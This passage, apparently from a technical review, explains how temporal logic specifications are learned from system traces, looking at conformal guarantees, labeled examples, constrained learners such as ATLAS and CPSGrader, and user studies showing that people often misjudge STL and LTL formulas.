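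Wang and colleagues extend this method to many kinds of behavior and state that the guarantee concerns the label, not whether the run satisfies the formula. For example, the height limit learned for a robot task called "rotate" lies slightly outside the range of the recorded motions, so no test run of that task satisfies the task's formula. The method still classifies 71% of those runs correctly, because it compares how badly each run violates the formulas of the different tasks.

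They also show that a guarantee can hold for all runs taken together but fail for one group of them. On a synthetic data set with seven kinds of behavior and a target of 90%, the prediction sets contained the true label for only 46% of the runs of one kind. Calibrating each kind separately raised this to 87%. A guarantee that covers 99% of all drives could likewise fail on nearly every emergency stop, unless someone has chosen to check emergency stops separately.

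*From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (Chen, Giustini and colleagues, 2026) deals with mobile networks, where users report whether the service was good and the network records measurements such as delay and data rate. The method returns several formulas and guarantees that, with high probability, at least one of them predicts the users' verdicts with a chosen accuracy. The guarantee doesn't identify which one, so a separate rule picks the formula to use. The guarantee also assumes that the labeled traces are drawn independently from the same distribution. Of the guarantees here, this one is closest to what people want, because the users judged the service themselves.

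*pacSTL* (2025) starts from an existing formula. It uses sampled runs to compute regions that contain the system's state at each moment with high probability, then computes the lowest and highest robustness that a run inside those regions could have. These bounds indicate whether the system is likely to satisfy the formula, which is a form of statistical verification.

### Margins and discarded runs

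An engineer can change a tight bound by adding a margin or by discarding extreme runs before fitting it. Measurement noise is a common reason for adding a margin, but it can also push the tight bound too high. Suppose the true peak is 95 on every run, and the sensor adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 10 readings will be about 96.5 on average, and the highest of 1,000 about 98.2, so the tight bound rises as the set grows even though the machine behaves the same way every time. The bound needs room for the error if the formula will check future readings from the same sensor, but the engineer has to subtract the error if the formula is meant to protect a part that fails at a true value of 96.

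An engineer can delete some extreme readings because they are physically impossible, such as a car's speed jumping to 6,000 for a single sample. A peak of 97 is harder to judge when most peaks in the set are near 90. Somebody has to look at the whole trace, and perhaps ask the driver, to tell whether it is a faulty reading or part of the only emergency stop in the set.

Discarding a fixed share of runs is unreliable even when the engineer knows how common the fault is. Suppose the fault affects 1% of runs and always produces the highest peaks. An engineer with 1,000 runs might discard the top 10, the expected number of faulty runs. But the actual number varies from set to set, and there is about a 42% chance that it exceeds 10. In that case at least one faulty run remains, and its peak sets the bound.

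A learning program can also produce a formula that excludes some runs without anyone deciding that they are outliers. Wang and colleagues used the TeLEx score to tighten formulas for three kinds of ship movement. All ships of one kind share a threshold, so moving it closer to most of them caused some others to violate the formula. The share of test runs that satisfied the formula for their own kind fell from 92% to 87%. With a weaker penalty for violations and less weight on tightness, it fell to about 70%. These weights determined how many ships the formulas stopped covering, and the program had no information about whether those ships had done anything wrong.

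## Adding labels and constraints: a course grading tool and a robot example

Labels can supply some of the intent that unlabeled recordings lack. In *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* (2017), human experts mark runs as "good" or "bad" before mining. How much of their intent the formula captures depends on which runs they label, what the labels mean, and who chose the template.

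### Grading student robots

In 2014 the University of California, Berkeley, ran an online version of its embedded systems course, in which students wrote programs to steer a simulated robot around obstacles and up a hill. As many as 2,213 students submitted a single lab, so the instructors needed an automatic grader. *CPSGrader* (Juniwal, Donzé and colleagues, 2014) describes a grader that first checks whether the robot completes the task in a representative set of environments. If the robot fails, the grader looks for symptoms of typical mistakes and gives the student a hint.

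In *Formal Methods for Lab-Based MOOCs*, Seshia (2014) explains that each test for a mistake combines an STL formula with an environment, such as an arena with obstacles and hills. The formula describes a fault, so it is the reverse of a requirement. If the formula holds on the simulated run, the student's program probably contains that fault.

Correct programs differ in wheel speed and strategy, and the hills and obstacles vary, so the tests contain parameters. An invented test for a robot stuck against an obstacle could be "at some moment the speed drops below 1 centimeter per second and stays there for at least τ seconds". Suppose two correct programs pause for 3 and 4 seconds while they turn, and two faulty ones stay stuck for 20 and 30 seconds. Any τ above 4 and up to 20 catches both faulty programs and neither correct one. According to Seshia, finding such ranges by hand is tedious,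 and it is easier to come up with good and faulty reference programs. CPSGrader calculates the ranges from these programs.

Each label concerns a particular fault, so it contains more information than "good" or "bad". A program that fails on the hill for another reason counts as free of the obstacle fault. The instructors also decided which faults to look for and wrote a template for each, so the tool only had to find the boundaries. The tests therefore cannot diagnose a fault nobody anticipated, and Seshia lists "unknown" faults as future work.

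According to UC Berkeley's page for the grader, 86% of students found its debugging information "crucial" for solving the exercises. Seshia's slides give the same percentage for students who found the feedback "useful". Seshia also reports that over 90% of the controllers that passed the grader worked on a real robot with no or minor changes.

The second figure is the better evidence, because a program can fail on a real robot whatever the labels and the simulator results are. But it comes from students who chose an optional hardware track, and it covers only programs that passed the grader, so it doesn't measure how many good programs the grader rejected. Neither figure compares the hints with an instructor's own diagnosis, which would directly test the learned boundaries.

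Labeling also takes an expert's time. *Clustering-Based Active Learning for CPSGrader* (Juniwal, Jain and colleagues, 2015) reduces this work by grouping unlabeled student programs into clusters and selecting a small number for the expert to label.

### What three correct labels leave open

Suppose an engineer accepts two runs of a machine, in which a signal x peaks at 90 and 95, and rejects a third, in which x peaks at 130. The intended limit is 120, but nobody has written it down. With the template "always x < p", every p above 95 and up to 130 separates the accepted runs from the rejected one. The table shows which new runs would pass under three of these values of p.

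| Peak of new run | Intended verdict | Tight (p = 95.1) | Middle (p = 112.5) | Loose (p = 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | accept | reject (wrong) | accept | accept |
| 115 | accept | reject (wrong) | reject (wrong) | accept |
| 125 | reject | reject | reject | accept (wrong) |

The tight choice produces only false alarms, and the loose one produces only missed faults. If new peaks are spread evenly between 95 and 130, the tight choice misjudges about 71% of them, the middle choice 21% and the loose choice 29%. The middle choice does best here, but that depends on the intended limit being 120. If the limit were 100, the engineer would have labeled the three runs the same way, but the middle choice would wrongly accept 36% of new runs. The tight choice would then do best, wrongly rejecting 14%.

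Some tools favor the midpoint because it maximizes the smallest classification margin. Chen and colleagues define this margin as a run's robustness multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, so a correctly classified run has a positive margin. In the example, the accepted run at 95 has a margin of p − 95 and the rejected run has a margin of 130 − p. The smaller of the two is largest at p = 112.5. This choice is at most 17.5 away from the intended limit, which is the smallest worst-case error possible.

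It also treats a false alarm and a missed fault as equally bad. If a missed fault is ten times as bad, and every limit in the gap is equally likely, the choice with the lowest expected harm is about 98.2. The engineer has to decide how much worse a missed fault is, since the labels don't contain that information.

A hundred more accepted runs that peak below 95 would not change the range of possible limits, but one labeled run that peaks at 112.5 would halve it.

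### A robot that should not get stuck

When the tool also chooses the shape of the formula, many more formulas fit the labels. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that moves between three regions, A, B and a dangerous region, R. A developer takes two traces from its log. In the positive one, the robot visits A and then stays in B. In the negative one, it starts in B, enters R and never leaves. A tool given these traces may learn the formula "the robot starts in A, and from the next step on it is always in B".

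Zhang and colleagues say this formula fails to capture the developer's intent to prohibit the unsafe scenario, which is slightly inaccurate. The formula does exclude that scenario, because a robot that is always in B from the second step on can't be stuck in R. But it also excludes nearly everything else, including starting in B or going back to A. The smallest formula that separates the two traces, "The robot starts in A", doesn't exclude the danger at all, because it permits a robot to start in A, move to R and stay there.

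Zhang and colleagues' tool, ATLAS, lets the user constrain the form of the formula. They suggest, for example, requiring the formula to mention R or to have the form "always ...". We can work out by hand how these two constraints affect the robot example, counting each operator and each proposition toward a formula's size.

| Constraint | Smallest formulas that separate the traces |
|---|---|
| None | "starts in A" |
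| Must mention R | Several, including "never in R", "not in R at the second step" and "starts in A or R" |
| Form "always ..." | "never in R", "in B from the second step on" and "keeps returning to B" |
| Both | "never in R" |

With both constraints, the result, "never in R", finally addresses the danger. It may still be too strict, because it forbids even a quick crossing, while Zhang and colleagues describe the ideal specification as one that keeps the robot from being *stuck* in R. To correct this, the developer could add a third trace, labeled positive, in which the robot starts in A, crosses R and then stays in B. The smallest formula under the same constraints would then be "whenever the robot is in R, it eventually leaves". But to think of that trace, the developer would first have to notice the difference between crossing R and getting stuck there.

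### How much of the answer is in the constraint

Zhang and colleagues show formulas learned with and without constraints for a short algorithm that two processes run at once. Each process has a critical section, which is code that only one of them should execute at a time. From a normal run, the earlier tool Flie may return the formula "process 0 starts at its first instruction". More traces may not help, since every run starts that way.

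The analyst then asks ATLAS for a formula of the form "always ...", with no other temporal operators, that mentions the two critical sections as much as possible. ATLAS returns "the two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time", which is the property such algorithms are designed to guarantee. But the analyst had already supplied most of this answer by asking for an invariant about the two critical sections, and ATLAS only had to find how they relate.

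Zhang and colleagues had planted a defect in the algorithm that can leave both processes waiting for each other forever. For the next formula, they labeled a run in which this happens as negative and required the formula to follow the order of the instructions in the code. ATLAS returned "whenever process 0 is waiting, it eventually enters its critical section".

The algorithm that produced the traces violates this formula. The mining loop for the gearbox and the diesel engine could not have returned it, because that loop loosens a formula until it fits every run collected so far. With a negative label, a tool can return a requirement that the system violates, and an engineer who checks the system against it will find the defect.

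In a voting machine example, the mined formulas can be compared with requirements that other people had written. The example is based on a fraud in Kentucky, where corrupt officials exploited a flaw in the system to change votes. In the negative trace, a voter leaves the booth before confirming the vote, and an official goes in, presses the back button and selects another candidate. ATLAS listed formulas in order of size, and Zhang and colleagues found two on the list that matched requirements from an earlier expert analysis of the machine. One states that a candidate is selected only while the voter is in the booth. The researchers still had to pick these two from the list themselves, and they knew what they were looking for.

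For a larger test, Zhang and colleagues generated 138 problems and specified the expected formulas for each. A tool solved a problem if it found one of these formulas within three minutes.

| Source of problems | ATLAS | Flie | LTLSketcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-process algorithm | 30 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Voting machine | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Repairing a robot arm's specification | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
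| Weakening a safety rule | 53 of 78 | 30 of 78 | 11 of 78 |

(LTLSketcher fills in templates but can't express all the constraints. Flie had to list formulas until it reached an expected one.)

This test is more demanding than most because separating the traces was not enough. But Zhang and colleagues wrote the constraints knowing which formulas they expected, so the results show only that a good constraint leads the tool to a known target. The evaluation had no participants, so it did not test whether an engineer who doesn't yet know the target can write such a constraint. Users have to state constraints in first-order logic, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge can be hard without training.

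In the last two rows of the table, much of the intent comes from an older formula. The robot arm's designer had already specified that the arm must reach a green region and avoid a red one, and now wanted it to visit a blue region too. ATLAS kept as much of the old formula as possible and added the new goal. Where an earlier specification exists, starting from it may be a more natural way to state intent than constraining syntax.

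### Formulas that separate by accident

A formula can classify every available run correctly by using a feature that has little to do with what makes a run acceptable. *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (Saveri and Bortolussi, 2024) includes an example with data from two versions of a simple system. In one, a quantity x grows at a rate of 3% of its value per unit of time, and in the other it shrinks at the same rate, with a little noise in both. The paper's tool returned the formula "at some point from time 70 onward, x ≤ 1.16", which classified every test run correctly.

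Neither 70 nor 1.16 appears in the equations, and the tool's design explains both numbers better than the system does. The tool takes its formulas from a database whose time bounds lie on a grid of ten evenly spaced points between 0 and 100. Its thresholds also come from a ten-point grid, which the tool rescales to fit the data. The search favors formulas with the largest difference between the two classes' average robustness, relative to their spread. Raising the threshold in this formula adds the same amount to the robustness of every run, so the score is the same at 1.16 as at 100. Saveri and Bortolussi then report the formula with the lowest error on the test data.

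The formula works because of where the recorded runs start and how long they last. Ignoring noise, and taking one sample per unit of time, a growing run that starts at 1 reaches about 8 by time 70, while a shrinking run that starts there has fallen to about 0.12. But a growing run that starts at 0.1 has reached only 0.82 by then, so it satisfies the formula and lands in the wrong class. (The paper also calls the growing runs "regular", although the formula fits the shrinking ones. It seems to have swapped either the equations or the labels.)

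*Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a program acting on such a formula. In the game FrozenLake, a player has to cross a grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. From two winning and two losing runs, the paper's tool learned that the player must eventually reach the goal and must never move up. The second rule is spurious, but it separates the four runs. A controller built from the two rules moved the player straight down into a hole.

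The researchers added this run as a negative example and mined again. The new formula required the player to avoid two of the three holes, and the next controller fell into the third. After one more negative example, the formula covered all three holes and the controller won consistently. The labels here came from the game, which ends when the player falls into a hole.

More runs do not always remove an accidental pattern. In CliffWalking, a related game, the player has to walk around a cliff along the bottom edge of the board. When Kouteili and colleagues trained on a single board, where the cliff was one row high, the resulting controllers won 17 of 50 games on boards of other sizes, whether the training set had 4 examples or 20. The learned rule keeps the player out of the bottom row except in the first column and at the goal, which is not enough when the cliff is two rows high. It also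 identifies the first column as the one whose number equals the goal's *row* number, because both happened to be zero on that board. Four examples were enough to win all 50 games when the training set included varied boards.

### What the tools of 2026 optimize

Many current miners still look for a small formula that separates the labeled traces. Some also tolerate wrong labels, which can discard what the designer intended. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* looks for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a chosen share of the traces. If 99 of 100 traces are positive and the only negative one shows a crash, the formula "true" qualifies at a tolerance of 1%, even though it permits the crash. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) similarly learns STL formulas by minimizing the share of misclassified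 runs.

*On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* presents a method that always finds a separating formula for timed events if one exists. In one of its examples, two delays add up to 4.1 time units in the positive trace and 3.8 in a negative one. Any boundary between these values would fit the traces, but the tool sets it at 4 because it works with whole numbers. The paper also tests learned formulas on 10,000 new traces from a model of a railway crossing controller, and the best one classifies 94.48% of them correctly. In this test, the model takes the place of the designer's intent. Half of the new traces came from a version of the model without its timing rules, so the test covers only the kinds of violation that this version produces.

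The smallest formula that separates the traces may not be the most useful one. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* gives the example of a developer who hopes to learn "whenever a happens, b eventually follows" but receives the smaller formula "a or not b", which also separates the traces. Kouteili and colleagues had the same problem with FrozenLake, where the smallest formula was often "the player eventually reaches the goal", with nothing about holes. They therefore made their tool learn a goal and a safety rule separately.

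*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* instead fixes the form of the formula to separate what the environment does from what the system must do. The paper then checks whether any controller could satisfy the learned formulas. All 98 formulas from the new tool, GR1MINE, passed. Without constraints, ATLAS returned 51 formulas, 12 of which no controller could satisfy. One of these 12 required a sender to eventually make a request, which the controller cannot cause. Constraining ATLAS to a simplified version of the same form solved that problem but slowed the search so much that it finished only 23 of the 120 tasks within three minutes.

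This check removes requirements that no system could meet, but an unwanted formula, such as "The player never moves up", can still pass. Kouteili and colleagues' test on new boards is closer to a test of intent, because the rules of the game define winning independently of the training examples. It detected the faulty cliff rule, even though that rule had separated the training runs perfectly.

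## Two experiments on whether people can validate temporal logic formulas

Anyone who knows the game FrozenLake would probably reject the rule "the player must never move up." Papers on mining often rely on this kind of review when they call their output interpretable. An engineer reads the formula, compares it with the system's purpose, and rejects it if it is wrong. If engineers do this reliably, their review could supply the intent that the traces and labels lack. Otherwise, they would approve formulas nobody wants, and their approval would make those formulas look like requirements.

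### Claims of interpretability

İsık, Aydin Gol and Cinbis (2024) write in *Learning to Estimate System Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic* that LTL formulas "are easily understood by human experts", citing the survey by Bartocci and colleagues. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) calls temporal logic "compact and interpretable", but also describes writing such formulas as complex and error-prone, especially for non-experts.

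In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, examined the evidence for claims that people can interpret temporal logic formulas. They searched a large database of academic papers for work from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable" or "explainable". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret the formulas. Three of the 25 cited social science to support their method, but none built the cited findings into their algorithms. None of the 25 had asked anyone other than the authors to interpret a formula.

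A search of one database misses papers, and a claim may be true even if nobody has tested it. According to Siu and colleagues, researchers who call a formula interpretable seem to mean that most of its numbers stand for something and that it isn't too long. As a simple case, they quote a formula that Aasi and colleagues learned from data in 2021. It holds if either z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and the velocity v_y stays at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490, or z doesn't stay below 1.69 throughout 470 to 491 and y falls below 10.54 at some moment between 473 and 491. Each part is clear, but it is hard to picture which runs the whole formula allows, let alone judge whether those runs are desirable.

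### Does every permitted plan win?

To test the belief directly, Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults from a pool of public volunteers and by emailing research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The participants judged plans for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding the red players, who never move.

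Each item paired a map with an STL formula that restricted where blue could be and when. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, and chose one of three answers: the formula is valid, it is invalid because no plan can satisfy it, or it is invalid because some plan satisfies it and loses. Before starting, they learned the rules and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each participant then judged 30 items, picked at random from 60, and rated their confidence in each answer. They earned more for each correct answer.

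The formulas had between 17 and 49 symbols. Each item showed the raw formula, a decision tree, or a text version that used English words for the operators and indented the nested parts.

An invented example shows why the task is hard. The robot starts at home, and the formula is "at some moment in the first 20 steps the robot is at the flag, and at some moment in the first 30 steps it is at home". A robot that reaches the flag at step 12 and returns home at step 24 satisfies the formula and wins. But being at home at step 0 already satisfies the second half, so a robot that walks to the flag and stays there also satisfies the formula, and it loses. The correct answer is therefore "invalid", and a participant who pictures only the first plan will miss it.

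On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 items right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would have scored about 33%. Since half of the formulas were valid, answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, although participants had no way of knowing that. Someone who saw that a formula was invalid but picked the wrong reason presumably got no credit, so the 45% may understate how well people can tell valid formulas from invalid ones.

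Many participants preferred the text version, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Someone who reads the invented formula above in plain English still has to notice that "at home" is true at the start.

### Approving formulas that permit a loss

Participants were right more often than wrong about valid formulas, but wrong more often than right about formulas that allowed blue to lose. Both differences were large (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and approved the formula once they found it.

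That habit would be especially unhelpful with formulas mined from a faulty system, because any normal run the reviewer pictures will probably satisfy them.

The experiment doesn't show how often people notice the opposite error, a formula that is too strict. A formula counted as valid if every plan it allowed would win, even if it ruled out most other winning plans. Tight bounds fitted to a few runs are often too strict in this way.

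Thirteen participants rated their familiarity with formal methods at 4 or 5 out of 5. Siu and colleagues lowered some participants' ratings after reading their explanations, since a few had mistaken everyday arithmetic for formal logic. Participants with greater familiarity tended to score better, but the correlation was only 0.28, and scores varied widely even among the 13. These 13 were very confident, but no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, though with so few people a small difference could have gone unnoticed. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. If engineers behave the same way, a team can't use a reviewer's confidence to decide which approvals to recheck.

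Formal methods experts may lack practice at this task. They often write specifications or build tools that process them, but they seldom check a formula by hand for behaviors it wrongly allows. Siu and colleagues suggest that training in auditing or quality assurance, where people look for ways to break rules, might help more than training in logic.

### How trained readers misread short formulas

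People reach some wrong verdicts because they misunderstand the formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied this for LTL in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed it.

Their study had four rounds. In the first, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote and answered questions, which gave the researchers a list of possible misconceptions. They then tested these on 57 students from the following year, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 further students who explained their reasoning aloud. When asked to put a short formula into English, the three groups were wrong 23%, 15% and 24% of the time. (They did much worse at writing formulas, with error rates of 47%, 28% and 47%.)

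The formulas described simple things, such as colored lights on a panel. The table shows four of the misreadings.

| Formula | What it means | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Red until Blue | Blue comes on at some point, and Red is on until then | Blue may never come on, as long as Red stays on |
| Red until Blue | Red may stay on after Blue comes on | Red has to go off when Blue comes on |
| If Red, then Red three steps later | Applies only at the first step | Applies at every step |
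| Eventually, always Red | Red may go on and off before it stays on | Red stays on from the first time it comes on |

The first misreading was the most common. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 made it when translating formulas. Two of the researchers, who each saw only some of the questions, also made it.

The third one matters for miners that look for the smallest formula. Such a tool might return "if the door is open, the motor is off", without "always" in front. This formula constrains only the first moment of a run, so a motor that starts later with the door open doesn't violate it. A reader who assumes the missing "always" will approve the formula thinking it covers the whole run.

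Greenman and colleagues also asked whether a particular trace satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed those answers and found a bias similar to the one in their own experiment. People were generally right more often than wrong, but in one round the difference was not significant for traces that violated the formula. The cause may be a specific misreading of "until" rather than a general tendency to approve. In the round where students reasoned aloud, nine of the 14 errors on these questions came from this misreading, the first in the table, which always leads a reader to accept a trace that violates the formula.

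The participants worked without software, and a tool that runs formulas would have exposed some of their mistakes. But Greenman and colleagues point out that if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way, the user won't see a counterexample that reveals the mistake. This happens when a formula is mined from a faulty system.

### Making people construct example runs

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better when they have to work with a formula instead of just reading it. This second experiment came from the same laboratory, and Siu was again a co-author. The participants were 55 adults, again mostly from the general public. The game was simpler than before. The blue robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged ten formulas, with only two possible answers,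 valid or invalid. The formulas were longer than in the first experiment, at 43 to 97 symbols, but used English words for the logical and temporal operators.

A control group only gave answers. The other two groups had to support each answer with example runs drawn on the grid. They had to draw three winning runs that satisfied the formula before answering "valid", or one losing run that satisfied it before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked every run and rejected any that violated the formula. The other group got no feedback.

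Hurley and colleagues excluded four people who thought aloud during the task and eight who seemed to have given up, based on signs such as very short answering times. By the paper's counts, that leaves 43 people.

| Group | People analyzed | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Example runs, no feedback | 15 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Example runs with feedback | 15 | 67% | 40 minutes |

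Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Each group did better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the differences between the groups were not significant. The groups were small, so the effect of building runs with feedback is uncertain: a rough 95% interval runs from 6 points worse than the control group to 16 points better. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a useful one is still possible. Building runs with feedback also took participants about twice as long.

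The 65% isn't directly comparable to the 45% in the first experiment, because guessing is right half the time with two answers and a third of the time with three. If people either know the answer or guess at random, 45% with three answers means they knew about 18% of the items, and 65% with two answers means they knew 30%. Even this comparison is shaky, because the games and formulas were different and the second figure leaves out people who gave up.

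### Right runs and wrong verdicts

In the group without feedback, 34% of participants' example runs broke the formula they were supposed to satisfy, although a suitable run always existed. Some runs missed a time limit by one step, while in others participants ignored whole parts of the formula. In the group with feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 runs, or 21%.

But people who understood a formula well enough to build correct runs could still reach the wrong verdict. For formulas that permitted a loss, the runs behind wrong answers were more likely to satisfy the formula than the runs behind right ones. This makes sense because many formulas that permit a loss also permit plenty of wins, so a participant could find three winning runs that satisfied the formula and conclude that it was valid. Some participants correctly answered "invalid" but supported this with a losing run that the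 formula forbids.

A formula is invalid if even one losing run satisfies it, so three winning runs don't prove it valid. One participant looked for losing runs by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged. If it couldn't get tagged, they asked whether it could fail to reach the target in time. In effect, they did by hand what a falsifier does. Hurley and colleagues suggest training reviewers to look for such cases, or having software show them runs that only just satisfy the formula.

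The first experiment found strong evidence of a bias toward approving formulas, but the second did not clearly show the same bias. In the second, whether a formula was valid had no significant effect on how often people judged it correctly. This was so even though two of the groups had to build a losing run before rejecting a formula, which might have been expected to encourage approval. Either the bias depends on details of the first experiment, such as its three answers, or the second experiment was too small to detect it.

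Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy, since it did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any of the three groups. Participants with more experience in science and engineering were more confident in general, and this relationship was stronger for wrong answers than for right ones. Familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference to accuracy this time, but only seven people rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5.

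### What a review at 65% would catch

As a hypothetical example of what such accuracy would mean for mining, suppose a tool returns 100 formulas, 20 of which don't match what the designers want, and a reviewer judges 65% of each kind correctly. The reviewer approves 52 good formulas and 7 bad ones, and rejects 28 good ones and 13 bad ones. The share of bad formulas falls from 20% of those returned to about 12% of those approved, but about a third of the bad formulas are approved, and about two thirds of the rejected formulas are good.

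Three reviewers who made their mistakes independently and took a majority vote would be right about 72% of the time. Voting would help less in practice, because the students and researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study tended to misread the same formulas in the same ways, and reviewers who share a misunderstanding would outvote one who reads the formula correctly.

A reviewer strongly inclined to approve formulas would do even worse. If they approved 80% of the good formulas and 70% of the bad ones, 18% of the approved formulas would be bad, barely less than before the review.

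### How far the results carry

The 65% figure doesn't measure how accurately an engineer would review a controller. Most participants in the two experiments were new to formal methods, and they judged an unfamiliar game in a single session. The researchers wrote the formulas instead of mining them, and no participant was reviewing a system they had helped to build. Siu and colleagues say they don't tie their results directly to how people would perform in real robot validation.

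The way Hurley and colleagues wrote their formulas also made the task harder. They described positions by grid coordinates and avoided phrases such as "the distance from the red player is always more than 2", because these would have made the answers too obvious. Mined formulas can be of either kind. Every car designer understands what "Speed is always below 155.5" means, and the difficulty is knowing whether 155.5 is the right number. The formula about z and v_y is closer to the ones in the experiments.

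The participants also had an easier task than an engineer would, because the rules defined winning and they therefore knew exactly what the designers wanted. With a goal stated that precisely, a computer could have checked the formulas without human judgment. People are needed when nobody has written the goal down, and then they also have to decide what they want. The students who judged program invariants for Staats and colleagues didn't have to make that decision either.

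Neither experiment found that longer or more deeply nested formulas were significantly harder to validate, although Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend in that direction. This gives little support to the idea that a formula becomes interpretable once it is short enough, but all the formulas were fairly short. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were much shorter than anything in a real system.

### What speaks for readable formulas

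Siu told MIT News that researchers mistake the precise meaning of formal specifications for interpretability, but that the results are no reason to give up on using such specifications to explain systems to people. Precise meaning is useful even when people misread formulas, because falsifiers and robustness scores depend on it.

*SPECOLA* (2026), which presents a tool for evaluating robots in simulation, relies on this. Researchers commonly test a robot's control program from hundreds of starting positions, which produces far more runs than anyone can watch. With SPECOLA, they write STL formulas about what the robot should do and use the robustness scores to pick out the runs worth viewing. The user starts from a formula they wrote and ends by watching the robot, so they never have to work out in their head everything that somebody else's formula permits.

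Knowledge of the system should also help reviewers. The designers of the diesel controller recognized a real fault once the researchers showed them the oscillation, though they had a trace to look at as well as a formula. The satellite engineers could tell from a learned assumption whether an expected input was missing.

Familiar subject matter can also mislead readers. Siu and colleagues describe older experiments by Vinter and colleagues with computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. When a formula mentioned real things, these readers tended to use everyday reasoning about those things instead of following the formula's logic. An engineer who knows how brakes should work may therefore notice a wrong limit in a formula, or may assume the formula describes the correct behavior when it doesn't.

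Explanations and diagrams might reduce such errors. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses a similar problem, that people without training in formal methods find it hard to tell whether a language model's formula matches the original sentence, even when the formula is well-formed. The paper has the model explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents, and discusses a program that draws formulas as timelines. A timeline could make it obvious that a rule applies only at the first step. However, participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment were no more accurate with the text version, although it also looked helpful and they liked it.

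### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports the most encouraging recent result. People with no training in logic described behavior they wanted to see from a software agent, using an interface called ASQ-IT that expressed their requests in LTL for finite runs. The paper reports that participants could form relevant queries and understood the results, though some had trouble with parts of the syntax and others found the number of options confusing at first. This is good evidence that beginners can use temporal logic with the right support. But the participants were asking for behavior they had in mind, whereas a reviewer of a mined formula has to think of behavior that nobody has mentioned.

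*SpecSyn* (2026) reports a study with 17 graduate students, all trained in a specification language for C programs. The students rated specifications from one to five on how well each helped them understand a program and how well it captured what the program was meant to do. Specifications from SpecSyn, a tool built on a language model, scored about as well as the reference specifications. These ratings show that trained readers found the specifications clear and convincing, but not whether they would have given a low rating to one that was subtly wrong. The confidence results from Siu and colleagues suggest they might not have.

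Results were less favorable for other formal languages. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people with programming experience an English description and four regular expressions, which are patterns that define sets of strings. Participants had to choose the expression that matched the description, or say that none did or that they were unsure. On the four problems, 22%, 26%, 50% and 62% answered correctly. Thirteen of the 50 used regular expressions regularly, but none of them solved both of the hardest problems. Another 50 people, given rules about who may access a document or a server, chose correctly 40% to 46% of the time. People who instead judged concrete examples did significantly better on some of these problems.

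In the problem with the lowest score, the correct words were those made of the letters a and b, at least two letters long, with a b in every even position. Nineteen people chose an expression that accepts only words with an even number of letters. Every word it accepts is correct, but it wrongly rejects "aba". The capture-the-flag experiment could not reveal this kind of error.

None of these studies gave engineers formulas mined from a system they knew and counted how many of the known errors they caught. The diesel controller would have made a good test. Researchers could have shown some of its designers only the mined formula, with its late settling time, and shown others the oscillating trace as well, then compared how many in each group suspected a fault.

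## Checking a candidate formula with examples, tests and user feedback

People often misjudge a temporal formula when they only read it, but an engineer can also test it, much as a programmer tests code. A program can check the formula for logical defects, and it can show the user particular runs to judge instead of the whole formula.

### Formulas that every run satisfies

*Formal Requirement Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) describes an online survey in which people with a working knowledge of temporal logic translated English requirements into formulas. The survey was still running at publication, so the paper reports only that even these people make mistakes, and gives an example.

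The requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds a car's speed goes over 100 and then stays above 100 for 20 seconds. One participant with a background in formal logic used "implies" where the requirement needed "and", and so wrote, in effect, "at some moment in the first 30 seconds, if the speed is above 100, then it stays above 100 for the next 20 seconds". Every car satisfies this formula, even one that never reaches 100. In logic, an "if ... then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so the formula holds if the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, the formula holds because the car is above 100 at the start and stays there for the next 20 seconds.

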